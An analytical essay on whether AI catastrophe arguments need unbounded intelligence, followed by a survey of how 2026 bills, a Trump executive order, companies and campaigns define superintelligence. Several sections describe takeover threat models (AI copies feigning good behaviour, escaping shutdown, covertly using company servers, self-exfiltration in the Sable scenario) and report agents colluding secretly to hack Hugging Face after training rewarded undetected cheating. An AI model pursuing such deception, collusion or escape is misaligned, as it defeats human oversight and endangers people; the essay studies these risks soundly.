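The Riemann proof shows how the disagreement might play out. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take one person about 24 years of full-time work, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. With the 3SUM result, specialists needed only weeks to find an algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. If mathematicians find a similarly short explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, that would support Deutsch, but there may be no proof short enough for one person to take in.

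## Whether arguments for catastrophic risk need unlimited intelligence

Kelly wrote that people who fear a takeover by AI assume that intelligence can grow without limit. Writing out the argument for catastrophic risk as premises shows where such an assumption would have to come in:

1. AI can come to exceed people at the abilities that decide conflicts, such as planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.
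2. AI with these abilities might act against human interests.
3. Its advantage would be large enough to overcome organised human resistance.

The second premise concerns a system's goals, not its capability, so we can assume it is true here. The other two depend on how AI's abilities compare with people's ability to stop it. Human defences are finite, so a finite advantage could be enough. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that many problems with controlling AI should appear before full superintelligence, and that assuming a superintelligence is therefore "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary".

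How large an advantage an AI would need also depends on which outcome one fears. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, looked in 2025 for ways AI could cause human extinction. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay from 2026, they ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. An AI able to start a nuclear war could therefore cause a catastrophe without being able to cause extinction.

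Writers disagree about where AI's advantage over people would come from. Some expect AI to improve itself very quickly, some expect it to find strategies that people can't foresee, and some think a very large number of ordinary minds would be enough.

### Rapid self-improvement

In Good's intelligence explosion, a small lead soon becomes a large one, because each machine designs a better successor. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this could go on for long. He is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, but he disputes that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was several orders of magnitude above the average person's. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. Bostrom's 2014 book includes a model in which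 intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence because fast growth often ends. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took about 18 times as much research as at the start.

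A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instant and the rest stay the same, the process is only ten times faster. For AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what it means.

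The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who he thought was not so very different from an average person, though the difference led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, can't show that the proportion holds through a long series of improvements. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

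The weakest point in Thorstad's case is the step from "ideas get harder to find" to "growth will slow down". Suppose each improvement makes AI researchers 10% more productive but makes the next improvement 20% harder to find. Each step then takes about 9% longer than the one before, and the 50th takes about 70 times as long as the first. If the two figures are swapped, each step takes about 8% less time, and the 50th takes about a seventieth as long as the first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so whether growth slows depends on whether researchers' productivity rises faster than the difficulty, and in 2024 there was little evidence about that.

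In autumn 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

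Some of METR's other figures fit Thorstad's view better. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated, but a bottleneck would produce the same pattern. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be

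1 / (0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9.

In that case, even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 1/0.48, or about 2.1, unless it also helped with the other 48%. METR's view that there are no significant obstacles implies that AI can help with that 48%.

Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's estimate is for "well specified tasks" and that METR's researchers disagreed with each other on some points.

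People were also still directing the research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many models that predict an explosion assume AI has completely taken over the research, and that AIs doing research could run into diminishing returns just as people do.

One year of doubled speed is far short of a sustained explosion, so it doesn't resolve Thorstad's doubts about a thousandfold increase. But the risk argument requires only that AI get far enough ahead before people can respond. If AI took 20 years to go from matching the best people to being well ahead of them, governments and companies would have time to change laws and improve security, but in six months they would barely have started. A short burst of growth that stopped at a modest level could therefore be more dangerous than slow growth to a much higher one.

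Some signs already suggest that warnings could come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR also thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

### Strategies nobody can foresee

A system might also win by planning better than people do, whether or not it improves itself. An AI with the "superpowers" in Bostrom's book could hack, manipulate people, get rich, develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build, and avoid any plan that people could detect in time to stop.

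People often ask how exactly an AI would cause a catastrophe. The usual answer is that nobody can know, but it would find a way. Critics object that this answer can be given to any proposed defence. If someone suggests cutting the power, the AI would have foreseen it, and if someone suggests keeping the AI off the internet, it would talk a guard into connecting it. The critics argue that the answer explains nothing because nothing could count against it. It would also lead us to expect a superintelligence to beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, which is impossible.

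In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example from chess. Nobody can predict the moves of the engine Stockfish, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. But it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. So it can be reasonable to be confident about how a contest will end without knowing the steps that lead there.

This is a good reply to the demand for a detailed plan, but the confidence in Stockfish comes from many games played under fixed rules, with equal pieces at the start. The prediction is much less safe when one side starts with an advantage. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5, although he had a small advantage at the start of each game, such as an extra pawn. In 2020 Komodo played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights, and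 lost 5–1. From an equal start, its rating would have given it an expected score of about 99%. Programs trained specifically to play without a knight have since done much better, so a cleverer player can overcome a larger handicap. But there is a limit, because a player with only a king can't give checkmate, however clever they are.

Efficiency, Yudkowsky's test for superintelligence, has the same limit, because a system that always chooses the best available plan still loses if every available plan would fail.

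The claim that a superintelligence "would find a way" therefore depends on how many ways there are, and we can look for evidence of that in each field. There seem to be many in software. AI has found flaws in Linux kernel code that was public and that experts had read for years. An AI that kept such flaws to itself would have options that defenders didn't know about, but defenders with similar AI could find and fix the same flaws, so the advantage might not last. There seems to be much less room to do better than people at forecasting world events, where the best AI systems have only matched professional forecasters.

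This version of the argument needs AI to be well ahead of people, but only in a few fields, and those fields must still have strategies that people have missed. It also needs the AI to start with enough money, computers and helpers to carry out its plans.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an argument in 2022 that doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes it arrives around 2036 and takes his cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

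Training a model takes much more computing than running it. If training takes T operations and one copy needs r operations per second, the computers that trained the model could run

n = T / (r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With T = 10³⁰ and r = 10¹⁴, for example, n is about 320 million. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million copies. That would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

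These figures depend heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much, the same machines could run only about 3 million copies, somewhat more than the number of people in the US armed forces. But Karnofsky regards the first number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

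Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere to run where people can't switch them off. They might recruit people, by persuasion, threats or genuine offers, to rent servers and buy property for them. They might also find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work for the company. The AIs could defend a site more easily if companies had already given AI control of many robots and weapons.

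Karnofsky doesn't expect warning signs to be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. He also doesn't think having many different AIs would keep the peace if they had goals unlike ours and were willing to work together.

The argument about numbers is strong for work that divides easily. Three hundred million people could search an enormous amount of code for flaws, run scams in every language and make money in thousands of markets at once. The argument is weaker for inventing a new weapon if that depends on one rare idea, for the same reasons that ten thousand average physicists are a poor substitute for Einstein.

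Having many agents is also of little use unless they cooperate. The more than two million agents on MoltBook mostly ignored one another's posts. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents cooperated during a test to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

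Breakthrough Journal's essay gives a mundane explanation. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then switched off its usual safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. This may well be right. But Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs cooperating against people's wishes, and these agents did, whatever the cause. It doesn't follow that they would cooperate in an attack on people in general.

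Here the second premise is much harder to satisfy. One hostile system is enough in the story about unforeseeable strategies, but Karnofsky's requires most of the copies to be hostile at the same time, including many that people are using for defence. If half of 300 million copies sided with people, the other half would have no advantage in numbers. However, copies of one model probably share their flaws, so the number of different models people use, and how differently companies train them, could matter more in this case than how intelligent any of them is.

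### Intelligence is not power

All of these stories assume that minds can turn ability into control over the world. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies here too, since a system that has to wait for experiments can't think its way to a new weapon overnight. Kelly adds that simulations help narrow the possibilities, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, so somebody still has to check their results against reality.

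Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that technology and institutions have made people far more powerful over the centuries while their brains have stayed much the same. In their view, safety depends on how much power people give AI. They favour ordinary precautions, such as audits, monitoring and restricting each system to the permissions it needs. They also expect organisations to try AI on less important jobs before letting it run anything critical, so they should discover early if a system is unreliable.

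The disagreement is about how far intelligence can replace resources, which two toy formulas illustrate. Let q be the quality of a side's planning and r its resources, with both equal to 1 for the defenders. If a side's strength is √(q × r), an AI with one hundredth of the defenders' resources matches them once its planning is 100 times as good. If strength is the smaller of q and r, the AI's strength can't exceed 0.01, however well it plans. Real conflicts are a mixture of the two, since a good hacker needs little equipment but even a good general can't fight without fuel.

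But the formula treats r as fixed, and a capable AI would try to increase it. It could earn money, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over. The points made by Kelly and by Narayanan and Kapoor then concern how long this would take and whether people would notice.

People don't always wait until an AI has proved reliable before using it, either. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update, and the company put it back online within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies are more careful with power stations than with chatbots. But the Hugging Face agents used access that nobody had meant to give them, so limits on what an AI may do work only if they are secure.

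Another version of the objection is that human success depends less on intelligence than on qualities such as determination and courage. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, replies that whatever process improves an AI's intelligence can improve those qualities too. Software also doesn't get tired or lose interest. This is a fair answer about personal qualities, but a determined AI would still need physical resources such as fuel and laboratory equipment.

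### The systems an AI is connected to

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that the danger lies almost entirely outside the AI, because an intelligence that can't communicate or move anything harms nobody. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. Smallpox and asteroids are dangerous without any intelligence. Sotos concludes that we should make dangerous systems hard to misuse, whoever or whatever controls them.

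He supports this with a calculation. If N people each have a probability P of ending civilisation in any year, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended is about

0.693 / (N × P) years.

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that one has happened reaches 50% after 231 years. If a superintelligence is as dangerous as one more biologist, it shortens that time by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the time is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

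The result depends on the assumption that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is about as dangerous as 50,000 of the biologists. He regards 50,000 such people as the nearer and likelier threat. But adding that superintelligence to a world with 3,000 biologists shortens the 231 years to less than 13. The calculation therefore shows that a superintelligence adds little risk if many people can already destroy civilisation or if the AI is not especially likely to do so, but it doesn't show that either condition holds.

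Sotos also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Bostrom, that a superintelligence would foresee and evade every defence. If its plan required seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, he argues, the doses would take time to make, and people could interfere in the meantime, however brilliant the plan. He adds that snakes, which have tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year.

The delay helps only if people know that something is wrong. In Karnofsky's story, the AIs use the time to work normally and collect resources, so defenders may not realise they are under attack. The two views are compatible, because controls on the sale of dangerous biological materials, for instance, would slow an AI down whether or not anyone suspected it. Sotos's recommendation therefore makes sense even to someone who thinks he underestimates superintelligence.

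### Bounded does not mean small

Yudkowsky uses the supernova comparison to answer people who find the limits on superintelligence reassuring. A flame-retardant suit also has limits, and a supernova far exceeds them.

This answers the claim that the argument for catastrophic risk must assume infinite intelligence, but it doesn't show how far AI will exceed human defences. A campfire also has a finite temperature, and a good protective suit works against it for a while. Deciding which comparison fits requires evidence, field by field, about the gap between AI and the people who would resist it.

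Yudkowsky and Soares try to describe that gap in their 2025 book. They think humanity's defeat would be a safe prediction only against an AI far cleverer than people, and that physical limits easily allow one. But in their illustrative scenario, an AI called Sable is at first not much more intelligent than people. It copies itself out of the company that made it, makes money, gets people to work for it and has a disease released. It becomes much more intelligent only later. The scenario is not a forecast, since they expect a real AI to take some other route. But it shows that they don't think an AI would need infinite or near-infinite intelligence to begin defeating humanity.

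They also compare us to an Aztec soldier who watches the first Spanish ship arrive and can't imagine what a gun does. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the example shows how much damage a finite advantage can do. But it is awkward as evidence about intelligence in particular, because the Spaniards, who numbered only a few hundred at first, won with better weapons, tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox, which no one had planned. These are closer to the factors that Sotos, and Narayanan and Kapoor, say decide conflicts.

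### What kept the risk low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

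In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning the possibility that the models have aims their developers didn't intend. They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

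The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their text but removed nothing. The review is one group's best guess about one company's models, but it bears directly on the premises. On this account, people were safe in July 2026 because premises 1 and 3 were not yet true of those models, though nobody could show that premise 2 was false.

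That safety is temporary. The time horizons METR measures are still doubling every few months, and Jurkovic and colleagues would presumably give a different answer about models that were better at hacking or at hiding what they do. The review doesn't specify how capable models would have to be to change the answer, so we can't use it to work out how many doublings remain before then.

### If there is a low ceiling

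Suppose no AI system ever did better than the best person at anything. An intelligence explosion would stop as soon as AI caught up with the best people, and AI would have few strategies that a good team of human experts couldn't foresee. Karnofsky's argument would hardly change, because it assumes only human-level ability. Chips and electricity would also limit the number of copies, but hundreds of millions of copies could still be enough to matter.

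If the ceiling is somewhat higher, the other two arguments apply again in a limited form. AI might be 100 times faster than people at finding software flaws but barely better at diplomacy. A hostile system would then be dangerous wherever software controls something important, and a short burst of self-improvement could give it this ability before anyone had fixed the flaws. Only the claim that AI will surpass us so far that no defence in any field could work needs a ceiling far beyond human ability in nearly everything, and even that ceiling could be finite.

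Karnofsky's argument is therefore the least weakened if intelligence has a limit, but it requires that AI be cheap to run, that a great many copies turn against people together, and that people fail to shut down the data centres in time. A critic would do better to dispute those conditions, since showing that intelligence has a limit does not refute any of them.

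## How laws, companies and campaigns define superintelligence

A vague definition of superintelligence matters more in a criminal law than in a philosophical paper, because it could send someone to prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." A court would have to decide whether a particular system counts as a superintelligence.

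### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

In a one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system about as capable as an ordinary person would meet that test, so the ban would have covered AGI as well as superintelligence. The sponsors narrowed their definition within three weeks.

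Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most domains" instead of "a broad range". The Associated Press, which had an advance copy of the bill, also uses "exceeds" in its report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which covers the bills as introduced, uses "surpasses".

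| Version | Comparison with people | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 23 September | exceeds them across most domains | could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
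| Los Angeles Times, on the bill | exceeds them | could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| The Standard, on the bills as introduced | surpasses them across most fields | could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

A system has to meet only one of the two tests, the comparison with people or the danger.

Dropping "match" seems to exempt AGI, but whether it does depends on the comparison class, which none of these versions specifies. Suppose a regulator lists 100 domains and gets these results for a system:

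| Compared with | Ahead | Level | Behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a typical adult | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| a typical professional in the field | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| the best person in the field | 15 | 5 | 80 |

The system is a superintelligence under both wordings if "human" means a typical adult, and probably under neither if it means the best person in each field. The wording changes the result only in the middle row, where the system matches or exceeds professionals in 60 domains but exceeds them in only 45.

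The first AGI would probably resemble the top row, because AI abilities are uneven. So if the law refers to typical adults, its ban on AI that "exceeds" them would cover AGI too.

Both sides in a trial could cite evidence from 2026. A prosecutor could point out that AI had out-argued champion debaters and diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than a group of physicians. The defence could answer that in July the best AI agent matched a paid freelancer on only about one project in six. The verdict might depend on whether the court counts separate skills or finished jobs as "domains".

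The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could settle some of this by publishing a list of domains and a comparison class. Until it did, developers would have to guess. The Standard reports that the prison sentences would apply to people who breach certain provisions "recklessly". In American law that generally means ignoring a known substantial risk, so an honest mistake would be less likely to lead to prison.

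### A test based on danger

The second test is whether the system could destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how its abilities compare with anyone's. A system could therefore qualify while being worse than an ordinary person at most kinds of work. That makes sense if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level copies might never exceed people in most domains, but they could meet this test.

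It is much harder to apply, though, because nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could. A regulator could instead test parts of the ability, such as hacking, persuading people or avoiding detection, and then estimate whether together they would be enough. From the evidence behind METR's October review, for example, a regulator would probably conclude, with little confidence, that Anthropic's models were legal.

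How much damage a system could do also depends on things outside the model. A system that could do enormous damage with 100,000 chips and access to a power grid might be harmless on one chip with no internet connection. Better defences could make the same system safe a few years later. A law that bans a system because of its "capabilities" would need to specify what resources and opposition to assume.

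Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents. The agents cooperated and tried to hide what they were doing, which a takeover would also require. But breaking into one company is much less serious than disempowering humanity. The phrase "undermining the U.S. government" in the summary of 3 September would have been much easier to satisfy, since a successful hack of a federal agency or an influence campaign might qualify. The press release of 23 September mentions only "overthrowing" the government.

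American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give people fair notice of what is illegal. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law for vagueness, partly because judges had to imagine the typical case of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. Someone on trial for building a system that might have disempowered humanity could make a similar objection.

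The bill partly avoids the problem by shifting the burden to developers. It would pause advanced AI development until the new department had safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and the department could refuse without proving that the system could defeat humanity.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, "by its sponsors' own account". The press release claims that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. But none of these abilities alone makes a system capable of disempowering humanity, so the objection is weak against the second test.

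It is stronger against other parts of the bill. In the release, Casar also promises to halt AI's ability to develop new AI "instead of humans", and according to The Standard, the bill would restrict systems that could help create a superintelligence. A good coding assistant might do that, though the researchers using it would still direct the work, so much would depend on how the department interpreted "help".

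### Adding autonomy and self-modification

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, sets three conditions that a superintelligence must meet. One, worded much like the September summary, is that the AI matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It must also be able to operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, and to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

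Joining conditions with "and" makes a definition narrower. A system that exceeded every human at every kind of reasoning, but only answered questions one at a time and couldn't alter itself, would be a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill but not under S. 2938. In practice, S. 2938 would still cover many such systems because its definition refers to easy modification. A programmer can often make a model that answers questions work for days by letting it call itself repeatedly and giving it tools and a place to keep notes.

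A leading system of late 2026 might come close to meeting all three conditions. METR's time-horizon measurements are some evidence of long autonomous operation, although test tasks are usually much less open-ended than real jobs. AI also does much of the work of improving AI, but people still decide which improvements to make. The comparison with humans would again depend on which humans the bill refers to.

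A vague definition would do less harm in S. 2938 than in the Sanders–Casar bill, because S. 2938 doesn't ban superintelligence. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require developers of advanced systems to take part, and ask the department to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Officials would use the definition to decide what to look out for, whereas under a criminal ban a jury would have to use it to decide whether to convict someone.

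Neither S. 2938 nor the Sanders–Casar bills had become law by December 2026. All three lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### "Super Intelligence" without a threshold

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". His executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, covers official letters, websites, reports and other documents. It doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

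The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An e-mail filter that predicts whether a message is spam is therefore a Super Intelligence. The definition doesn't require a system to outperform any group of humans, on any range of tasks or by any margin. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, which Counsel Stack reproduces, used the same paragraph of the statute to define "artificial intelligence", so the two terms have the same definition.

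The choice of name was about public opinion. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". The order also claims that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and that they help Americans do "what was previously impossible" in nearly every field. The second claim compares people who have AI with people who don't. Other tools, such as telescopes, have also let people do what was previously impossible, though only in a few fields.

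The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects those abilities. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public by early December, though one may exist because Kratsios only had to send it to the president. The definition would be awkward to write. If it sets a threshold that excludes spam filters, officials will need another name for them, but the order tells the executive branch not to acknowledge the use of "AI". Without a threshold, the term can't distinguish today's leading systems from the software of 20 years ago.

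The two meanings have already caused confusion in politics. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump's promise to the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar's reply that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Common Dreams thought Trump was plainly unaware that the word has a specific meaning in AI. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general, which most of his opponents also want to do in some form.

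In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon require companies to use the term as well. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. The commission could instead issue guidance or question companies about their filings. Under a binding rule, a bank that had installed a customer-service chatbot and a laboratory trying to build AI that surpasses all of humanity might have to use the same term to describe their projects to investors.

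The order doesn't bind the states, and California has refused to adopt the term.

### Company usage

Companies were already using the word loosely. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter that promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which would help people achieve their goals, create things and be better friends. The letter does not specify how capable an assistant must be to count as superintelligent. Wang's warning about a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people also came from Meta, so even within one company the word can mean a helpful assistant or a threat to human control.

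In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and works within limits. He expected much of it to specialise in particular fields, such as medicine, whereas Bostrom's definition requires broad coverage. Microsoft's usage also makes safety part of the definition, which could encourage people to assume that whatever the team builds is safe.

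OpenAI's definition is more demanding because it compares AI with the smartest people assisted by AI. None of these usages has legal effect, but they contrast oddly with the Sanders–Casar bill. A diagnostic system that outperformed every doctor and could do nothing else would be a superintelligence by Microsoft's definition, but the bill's ban would probably not cover it because it would not exceed people across most domains. A general assistant that beat a typical adult at most things might be illegal under the bill, even if its maker never called it superintelligent.

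### Banning something that nobody has built

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. This prohibition could end, unlike the Sanders–Casar ban, which is permanent. The statement does not specify how many scientists would have to agree or how to measure public support.

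The campaign's statement defines superintelligence in the paragraph before its demand, where it describes what leading AI companies have the stated goal of building. This works well for a campaign, because companies can hardly call the definition unfair if it matches their own ambitions. As a legal test it would be easy to evade, since a company could stop announcing the goal and carry on with the same research.

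The definition also sets a high bar. No system of late 2026 is close to outperforming all humans at essentially everything, so a law that used this definition would not restrict any existing product. People who want to ban superintelligence but keep using AI may find that attractive. But the law has to stop a project before it succeeds, and nobody can measure whether a system outperforms all humans until someone has built it. Developers can't predict very precisely what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a company could begin training a system that everybody expected to be legal and end up with an illegal one.

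Traffic law deals with a similar problem by banning dangerous driving and also setting speed limits. A driver at 100 miles an hour on an empty road may not endanger anyone, but speed is easy to measure and drivers know the limit in advance. Proposals to limit computing power apply the same idea to AI.

### Computing power as a stand-in

These proposals usually limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Operations are on a ratio scale, so 10²⁵ operations are exactly ten times as many as 10²⁴, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. The House bill for the Sanders–Casar pause generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. S. 2938 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

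An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting and moving data, so suppose a developer gets 40% of it. Ten thousand chips would then need

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $14 million. A project of that size is hard to hide, because it needs a building, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. A treaty inspector could count the chips and read the power meter without knowing how intelligent anything was.

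Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) had already taken this approach further in March, when it drafted a bill on AI. The bill's findings quote the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, but its rules concern buildings and equipment such as server racks. The bill, as published by the U.S. Senate (2026), would ban the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

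The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with much lower limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to break the ban sooner would need enough chips to come under monitoring.

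A limit on computing power doesn't measure ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests after about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The House bill's definition would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, while the draft treaty would have banned both. A lower limit catches more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones, such as a large model that only predicts the weather.

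Training methods also keep improving. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take less than 4 × 10²³ in three years, which is below even the draft treaty's limit. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, and a limit on training doesn't restrict how many copies they run.

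The House bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year to deal with this. To choose the new number, the secretary would need to know how capable models of each size had become, which would still mean comparing them with people.
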